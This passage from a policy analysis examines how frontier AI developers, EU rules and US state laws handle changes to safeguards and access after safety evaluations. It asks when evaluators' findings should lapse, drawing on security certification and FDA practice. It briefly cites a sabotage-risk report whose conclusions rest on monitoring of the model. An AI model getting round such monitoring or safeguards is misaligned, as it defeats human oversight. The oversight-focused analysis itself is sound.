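Changes to safeguards fall under a looser rule. Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with what the risk report describes, or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next risk report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can therefore change a safeguard and explain the change months later.

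This rule extends to safeguards that Anthropic plans to introduce shortly. Anthropic puts its more ambitious plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the roadmap's goals are explicitly not hard commitments, so an evaluator shouldn't assume a safeguard is coming just because it appears there.

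### When is a model "publicly deployed"?

Anthropic published its system card and risk update for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after many launch partners had been using the model for several weeks. In *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critic argued that Anthropic had probably broken the February rules, because the partners' access already counted as public deployment.

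The policy did not define public deployment, so the critic looked at how Anthropic had used the term. Anthropic's system card quoted the rule for publicly deployed models to explain why the company was publishing a risk update, although only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore seemed to regard some limited releases as public. If the release to more than 40 additional organisations counted, the critic saw no principled reason to exclude the earlier release to the launch partners. A misaligned model working on those partners' software could affect much of the internet. The critic thought the natural boundary was between use inside Anthropic and any use outside it.

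A commenter who does not work at Anthropic gave the reading most favourable to the company. On this view, a model is publicly deployed when the general public can access it. The public could not access Mythos Preview, so the rule did not apply in March or on 7 April, and Anthropic published more than it had to. The awkward passage in the system card might have come from an earlier card, or from a draft made when Anthropic still planned a general release. Other commenters answered that the policy would then not cover releases to a few outside organisations. One of them had lost patience with the defence that Anthropic had never technically promised something.

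The favourable reading fits ordinary English better, since few people would call a model public if they can't use it. But if that reading is right, Anthropic misdescribed its reason for publishing. The reading also leaves out the kind of release for which Anthropic chose Mythos Preview's partners. The policy's text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

The critic was less sure about the 30-day rule. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February. If Anthropic determined that day that the model was in scope, it had until about 26 March to publish. If it determined this on or after about 8 March, publishing on 7 April met the deadline. The policy sets no date by which Anthropic must decide whether a model is in scope, so a company could extend its deadline by delaying that decision. The February risk report, published the day staff got the model, covered nothing more capable than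 Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic may also have decided that the model was never in scope. It called the misalignment risk very low but higher than for previous models, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that amounts to "significant risks above and beyond" those of the public models. An outside evaluator can't check whether Anthropic complied without knowing what it decided and when.

The critic thought these details mattered little for catastrophic risk in themselves, but worried that a company that struggles to follow its own checklist may also make poor judgements under pressure, when the questions are much harder than whether a release is public.

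### What Anthropic changed later

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and early July. Anthropic (2026) described its 2 April changes as clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance. The 29 April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role in outside reviews. In May, Anthropic refined how it analyses individual models between risk reports.

Under the July version, Anthropic compares a newly deployed model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a risk report, a system card or elsewhere. Under the February version, it compared new models only with those in the latest risk report. The new wording avoids repeating work, but it handles changes of access poorly. Suppose Anthropic analyses a model on the assumption that 50 partners will use it, then opens the same model to everyone three months later. The model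 has already been analysed and is no more capable than before, so the rule on public deployment requires no new analysis. The next risk report might address the wider access if Anthropic counts the earlier restriction as a mitigation.

Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy requires. When it released Fable 5 in June, it reassessed the outside pathways even though the model scored only slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the company's capability index.

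The July revision also lets a risk report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted time to write a thorough report without adding last-minute changes. The August report used all 30 days. This allowance lengthens the time readers could wait to learn of a changed safeguard to about seven months. If Anthropic changes a filter the day after the period covered by a report, that report can come out up to 30 days later without mentioning the change, and the next can follow six months after that. Anthropic may tell readers sooner, as it did with its biology filters in August.

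Outside reviewers learn about changes through the risk reports. Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated research and the report's redactions would stop readers from judging the conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers get the private version of the report within a week of Anthropic's board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days.

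A reviewer can learn what changed in the previous period and say publicly whether the report gives enough information. But METR, or any other evaluator that reached a conclusion about an earlier model, has no right to be told when Anthropic changes the conditions the evaluator assumed. Review may soon become compulsory, since Anthropic said in November that it might be about to meet its threshold for accelerated research.

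### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised a safety case for any model reaching a critical capability level, its term for an ability that could lead to severe harm without protections. A corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general availability, which would not cover a release to a few vetted partners. Google DeepMind would update the case after launch through red-teaming and revised threat models, but it set no fixed interval for the updates. In its September 2025 revision, it described the reviews as coming before external launches, which is broader, and extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Neither version gave earlier evaluators a right to be told about changes.

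### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and developers can sign a code of practice to show how they meet them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026, describes how the company does so. Under the framework, OpenAI writes a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. For models subject to the EU law, it promises to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Possible causes include further training, a serious incident, or a new use or integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk.

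This rule suits deployment premises better than the company policies do, because its test is whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold. OpenAI also says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. That is close to a list of the premises that the justification depends on. An evaluator could use it to know exactly which changes to watch for, but OpenAI does not promise to share it with evaluators.

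Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. If something else prompts the assessment, the developer has a reasonable time to finish it. The deadline is clear for a retrained model, but less clear when the developer gives more people access to an unchanged model. The developer must send an updated report within five business days to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. It has no similar duty to evaluators that worked on the earlier report.

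OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It makes an exception for a model if its capabilities have not materially changed, it is about as safe as or safer than one OpenAI has already assessed, or a more capable model is due within a month. The first exception could cover a model that had grown from 200 users to a million, though OpenAI would still have to update the report if the growth undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

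On a plain reading, the same change can have different consequences under these rules.

| Change | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | EU duties, as OpenAI describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model goes from vetted partners to everyone | New review if the Safeguards Report relied on trusting the users | No new analysis if Anthropic has already published one for the model | New assessment if wider access materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
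| The developer loosens a filter | New review if the Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies | Report the change if noteworthy, generally in the next risk report | New assessment if the looser filter materially undermines those reasons |
| Internal agents get more permissions | New review if the change is significant and a report no longer applies | Report the change if noteworthy; analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that the risk significantly exceeds that of models already analysed | New assessment if the new use materially increases risk and the model is subject to EU law |

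### State laws in America

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This definition is clearer than the one in dispute over Mythos Preview because it doesn't depend on whether the general public has access, though people could still argue about whether early partners were evaluating a model or using it.

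A wider release of an unchanged model would probably not trigger a new report, because the developer has not modified the model. It is harder to tell whether a change to a filter counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide this, so the answer depends largely on each company's own criteria.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, even if they launch nothing. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The summaries go to the state, so an evaluator whose conclusion depended on an internal permission wouldn't learn from them that the permission had changed.

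New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. These audits would give at least one outsider a reason to ask what had changed. But the auditor could learn of a change nearly a year late, and the audit would not by itself correct other evaluators' published conclusions.

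### Penalties for false statements

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for, among other things, intentionally or negligently answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. In New York, the attorney general will be able to sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

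For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, while a single Californian penalty would be at most $1 million. The Californian law may still matter more to evaluators. The European fine depends on what a developer tells the Commission, but California's ban on false statements is not limited to those made to officials, so a false answer on an evaluator's questionnaire could plausibly violate it.

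California law exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. When Anthropic's biological filters were missing from contractor traffic, an official who sincerely said that the filters were running might well have been covered. The exemption seems fair, since the threat of a penalty could otherwise discourage developers from answering evaluators' questions at all, but it gives evaluators little legal protection against the errors they are most likely to meet.

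Breaking a voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law. Anthropic says it uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy, and OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the framework it wrote for regulators. Even if the critic was right about Mythos Preview, the remedies in Anthropic's policy are mostly internal: staff reports, investigation, and notice to the board. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed the policy's procedures.

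The penalties for false statements also don't apply to a developer that truthfully describes a plan and later changes it. A regulator might require a new assessment of a wider release, but the evaluator's original conclusion would still be online, with no notice that its premise had changed.

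## Should a finding lapse when its premises change?

A finding lapses when readers should stop relying on it, either because time has passed or because a premise has changed. Evaluators rarely say in advance when that will be. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, finds that no current AI governance document fully specifies when its claims expire and who must then renew them, a gap the paper says results in "implicit permanent validity".

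An evaluator could put an expiry date on its finding, name the changes that would make it lapse, or promise to publish an addendum when something changes. It could also leave the finding unchanged as a dated record of what was true at the time.

### Four ways to treat an old finding

An expiry date is the easiest rule to apply, because a reader only has to check the date. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has used one since 2019. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), from the scheme's development board, sets a default of five years. But the date stays the same whatever the developer does in the meantime. If a premise fails at a random point in a six-month term, the finding remains in effect for another three months on average.

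Others want findings to lapse when something specific happens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit findings state their assumptions and be "automatically deprecated" when a key one no longer holds. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and GovAI, though it notes that not every author endorses every claim. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly calls for claims about AI agents to come with a statement of which changes invalidate them, which signals count as a warning, and how much testing must follow.

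With an addendum, the evaluator keeps the original finding and publishes a correction or update beside it. METR has made limited promises of this kind. Readers can then see what changed, but only if the evaluator knows about the change, has time to write about it and is free to publish.

PSA Certified, which certifies the security of chips and connected devices, is the clearest example of treating a finding as a dated record. Its certificates do not expire, but it expects readers to trust them less as time passes and recommends that holders consider renewing them every year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an evaluation as a "snapshot" and says the science is too young for anyone to certify that a system is safe. METR put the dates of its "Assessment Window" at the top of its Frontier Risk Report.

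Two events at Anthropic show how these rules might have worked. In April 2026 the company set aside the risk from outside use of Claude Mythos Preview, and nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to the public. The company's biological filters were also missing from contractor traffic for about eleven months before it disclosed the gap.

| Rule | Public release after nine weeks | Missing filters |
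|---|---|---|
| Six-month expiry | Ends the finding four months too late | Forces a new look halfway through, which helps only if the reviewer checks coverage |
| Lapse on a trigger | Works if the trigger covers similar models | Has no effect until somebody notices |
| Addendum | Works if somebody has a duty to write it | Comes only after discovery |
| Dated record | Readers have to connect the two events themselves | Wrong from the start if the finding assumed full coverage |

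The missing filters are the harder case because nobody made a decision that would have set off a trigger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report on rud.is, says that Anthropic revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. A date on the original rating would not have made it right. Only a fresh check of the premise could have helped, and an expiry date would prompt one, which is a reason to have an expiry date as well as triggers.

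### What evaluators and developers do now

METR's November 2025 forecast for OpenAI's models covered the next six months, so it had something close to an expiry date. The conclusion also depended on the trend not breaking, and METR could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. METR hoped to work with developers on ways to catch such breaks early. Readers could tell when the six months were over, but during that time they could not tell whether the trend had broken inside OpenAI.

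Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage is the nearest thing to a published lapse clause. Anthropic listed thirteen claims that the conclusion relied on, each with an example of what would cast doubt on it unless further investigation showed otherwise. Four of them are deployment premises:

| Claim | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Many forms of monitoring cover the model | Staff deploy a new model where a risk pathway clearly applies, and fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful sight of its behaviour |
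| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the important work in one such function, and no expert routinely reviews it closely enough |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on any language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't or doesn't stop it |

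The figure of 25 staff is useful because somebody could count them. The government condition is also well designed, since a news story about a rival's model would be enough to raise the question. But the list doesn't identify anyone who would watch for these events or tell readers about them. Anthropic used the list mainly to decide which new models the report covered, and it openly excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the report was missing two of the company's newer models on the day it came out.

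METR agreed that risk would also be low for later models within the stated scope. It suggested that Anthropic state more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Without that information, an evaluator can't tell which changes should make the finding lapse.

METR's own promises to update its reviews have concerned changes to documents. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the later version, and promised to publish an updated review if the revision contained anything else that materially affected its opinions.

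METR followed the same procedure in May for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Its original review covered the report as it stood on 27 April, and its updated review covered the version METR expected Anthropic to publish. In the original, METR criticized Anthropic for writing that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed the model met the threshold, when one had never directly answered the question. METR dropped this criticism and a minor one from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It put the two reviews side by side, recommended the original, and again promised a further update if the public version changed materially.

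This is good practice for corrections. Readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, and Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a report that METR has endorsed. But the promise applies only to changes in the report. If Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 new permissions the following week without editing the report, METR would have had no duty to look again. METR did address one change outside the report by stating that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

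### Why a finding should lapse

The main argument for letting findings lapse is that people keep citing a conclusion after its premises no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Someone who finds an old report has no reason to suspect that the developer has since changed an agent's permissions, and the evaluator's reputation makes the conclusion more persuasive than the developer's own claim would be.

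A further argument, inferred from the earlier cases rather than taken from these papers, is that the developer controls the premise. It can obtain a low-risk conclusion for 200 vetted users, open the model to a million people, and keep the conclusion on its website. This can happen without the developer planning it. A lapse rule would make the developer choose between widening access now and continuing to cite the finding.

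*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* proposes that AI governance documents adopt a default from DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools. Under DO-330, a tool's approval is presumed not to hold after a change, and the applicant has to show that it still does. The change needs no new validation if it demonstrably leaves the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives unchanged. This default would suit deployment premises well, because the developer knows when they change and the evaluator usually doesn't.

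### Why it might not

A capability result still holds when access changes. A model that fails half of all eleven-hour tasks will still fail half of them after a million people sign up. METR's November 2025 conclusion about OpenAI's models was mostly of this kind, since METR was looking for dangers that can arise before any public release. Letting such a finding lapse because of a wider launch would discard good evidence. The obvious answer is to let the risk conclusion lapse but keep the test result.

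Wider access can strengthen a conclusion. METR wrote in its March review that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. So a finding should lapse when access widens only if the evaluator had relied on access being restricted.

Evaluators may also not learn of a change, or may not be free to discuss it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so an addendum on the same terms would presumably have needed their approval too. Anthropic could veto the May review, although it let METR say throughout that a review was under way. METR wanted future restrictions to be limited to redactions, and its newer arrangement with Anthropic has no veto.

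If an evaluator says its finding will lapse when a premise fails, but never learns of the failure, readers will see no lapse notice and assume the finding still holds. They would be worse off than with a dated record, which they would not expect to be kept current. This reasoning is again an inference. It suggests that a lapse condition needs either a duty to notify the evaluator or a rule that the finding lapses unless the developer regularly confirms the premise. The second arrangement also helps with confidentiality, because the finding lapses when a confirmation doesn't arrive, and the evaluator need not reveal anything the developer told it.

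Reassessment is slow. METR began its review of the automated research section on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April, 52 days later. The AI Security Institute estimated that its light automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while its deepest tests can take several weeks. Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in two months. If each revision had set off a 52-day review, one team doing one review at a time would have needed about five months to finish them.

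In feedback gathered for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), one practitioner described robustness as valid only for a specific context and time, and another cautioned against reassessing after every minor change. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

An evaluator can mark a finding as lapsed without reassessing it. Marking it takes a few minutes, and the evaluator can decide later whether a new assessment is worth the money. Cost is therefore a good argument against frequent reassessment, but a much weaker one against telling readers that a premise no longer holds.

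Frequent lapses could also discourage developers from inviting outside evaluators. The evidence so far doesn't measure this effect, but the incentive is clear. A developer can avoid having to explain a lapsed finding to journalists by never commissioning an evaluation. Lapse rules would discourage evaluations least if they applied to every large developer, or if lapse notices made clear whether the developer had changed something or the evaluator had found a problem.

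### Security certificates and medical devices

Common Criteria certificates used to last indefinitely unless withdrawn. According to CCDB, buyers and regulators had no way to estimate whether a certified product was still suitable, because its surroundings and attackers' knowledge might have changed.

The reform separates technical validity from administrative validity. CCDB considers a certificate technically valid only on the day of issue, since nobody can predict new attacks. The five-year administrative term sets how long the product stays on the public list before moving to an archive. CCDB chose five years to balance the needs of certifiers and businesses, and a fresh assessment against current attacks can extend the term by another five. Users still have to judge whether the product suits their own environment.

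The scheme handles changes to the product separately, and treats the same version of a product in a new operating environment as a changed product. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) lays out the steps for a developer that wants to keep its certificate after a change:

1. The developer analyses the change and sends an impact report to the authority that issued the certificate.
2. The authority decides whether the effect on security is minor or major.
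3. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a maintenance report.
4. If it is major, an evaluator tests the changed product, reusing earlier work where possible, and the authority issues a new certificate.

The certificate does not cover the changed version until the developer has gone through this process. The authority may also demand a full re-evaluation for other reasons, such as the time since certification. For AI, the useful parts are the public addendum and having a separate party judge which changes are minor. The five-year term would be far too long, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a successor in less than three months.

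Medical device rules in the United States are a closer parallel to the problem of widened access. Many manufacturers must send the Food and Drug Administration a notification, called a 510(k), before selling a device. The rules require a new notification after a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or after a major change in its intended use.

FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* gives examples of changes that may need a new submission, including moving from prescription to over-the-counter sale, adding a new group of patients, moving from professional to home use, and changing the controls that prevent significant harm. In several of these cases the device could be identical. A blood test that a nurse can use safely may be dangerous if someone misreads the result at home. Moving from prescription to over-the-counter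 sale is much like extending access to a model from vetted partners to the public. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, that change can happen without a new analysis if the company has already analysed the model.

The FDA does not let a device manufacturer amend an existing 510(k), so a modification that falls outside it requires a new submission. Like AI developers, manufacturers first judge for themselves whether a change is significant. But they have detailed guidance, must document their changes and answer to a regulator, whereas an AI evaluator can rely only on what the developer agreed to.

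### Safety cases that change with the deployment

A safety case can be written so that it can be updated with new evidence as conditions change. Clymer and colleagues describe one for protections against misuse, which they call "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". Its claims stay the same, but the developer updates the numbers behind them by entering each new round of red-team results into its risk formula. The formula estimates risk for the month ahead, which is the most time the developer allows itself to correct a dangerous deployment.

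Each estimate can therefore be used for about a month. A developer that tested only occasionally would have to extrapolate between tests, and Clymer and colleagues would want it to do so more cautiously. They prefer continuous testing, perhaps through a standing bounty for anyone who beats the safeguards.

The example also shows why "any change to the filters" would be a bad trigger. The imagined developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a finding with that trigger would last a day. In the red-team tests, the filters update slightly more often than in the real product, because they also update after every three harmful requests that the model fulfils. The example's justification is that experts judge a novice gains nothing from more than three fulfilled requests a day, so the test is still a fair guide. An evaluator could treat many small changes this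 way, by asking whether the old test is still at least as hard on the safeguards as the new conditions are.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes a register that would make such judgements routine. For each piece of evidence, the register records the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and the components it depends on. Evidence about high-consequence claims must have triggers. When somebody changes a component, the size of the change and the strength of the dependency determine whether the owner only needs to log it, a person needs to confirm that the evidence still holds, or a retest is needed.

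For Mythos Preview, a register like this would list the score for building Firefox exploits as dependent on the model and the test tools, so new customers would not affect the score. It would list the decision to leave out harm through outside use as dependent on the number and type of customers. The June expansion to about 200 organisations would then have required at least a person's confirmation, and opening the model to everyone a new analysis.

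All of this stays inside the company unless the developer shares the results. An outside evaluator needs at least the figures its conclusion relies on.

### A sample clause

The invented public release from earlier can show what a workable clause might look like. The developer there tolerated 0.1 expected successful attacks a year. One user in 100,000 attempted misuse each year, and 10% of the attempts that got past the safeguards succeeded. With those two figures fixed, the limit reduces to one condition:

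users × share of attempts not blocked ≤ 100,000

Splitting this into two separate limits, "at least 90% blocked" and "no more than two million users", would be a mistake, because a product could meet both and still carry twice the tolerated risk.

| Users | Share blocked | Users × share not blocked | Expected successes a year | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50,000 | 0.05 | Holds |
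| 1,000,000 | 90% | 100,000 | 0.1 | Just holds |
| 1,900,000 | 95% | 95,000 | 0.095 | Holds |
| 1,500,000 | 92% | 120,000 | 0.12 | Lapses |
| 2,000,000 | 90% | 200,000 | 0.2 | Lapses |

The clause itself, which is an illustration and not taken from any evaluator's contract, could read:

1. This finding holds while the number of users, multiplied by the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop, is no more than 100,000. At one million users, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of attempts. If they stop 95%, the model may have up to two million users.
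2. The finding covers only the named model, and assumes that no more than 10% of unblocked attempts succeed. It does not cover a more capable model offered under the same name or to the same users.
3. Every month, the developer sends the evaluator the number of users and the latest red-team results.
4. The developer tells the evaluator 14 days before any planned change that would take the total above 75,000, and within two working days of discovering that the total has already passed that level.
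5. The finding lapses if the total passes 100,000, if a monthly report is more than ten days late, or six months after the evaluator last checked the figures.
6. The evaluator marks the finding as lapsed within two working days and does not need the developer's permission. The developer adds the same notice wherever it cites the finding.
7. The evaluator's test results stand as a record of what it measured on the stated dates.

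The six months run from the last check because publication often comes much later. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared more than three months after the period the report covered, so a six-month term starting at publication would have ended more than nine months after that period.

Under this clause, the developer notifies the evaluator of a change, and the evaluator notifies the public. Developers that already have to send updated reports to the EU's AI Office could send the evaluator a copy with almost no extra work. Staff and customers should also be able to contact the evaluator, since they may notice a change before the people who compile the monthly figures. If the evaluator hears of a change from a journalist, it could mark the finding "under review" while it asks the developer for an explanation.

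Suppose the red team makes 200 attempts and the safeguards stop 186, or 93%. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 97%, so the evaluator could not be sure it was above 90%. With 2,000 attempts and the same 93% rate, the range would narrow to about 92% to 94%. The clause should therefore use the lower end of the range. Counting users is also hard, because a single business customer may give thousands of people access to the model.

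The clause also depends on the evaluator's guess about how many users attempt misuse. The evaluator should print that guess beside the clause so that others can dispute it.

A release to vetted users would need a different trigger, because a single stolen account matters more there than the number of users. The finding should lapse on the first confirmed case of unauthorised access, and the developer should have to report any such case even if no one appears to have done harm.
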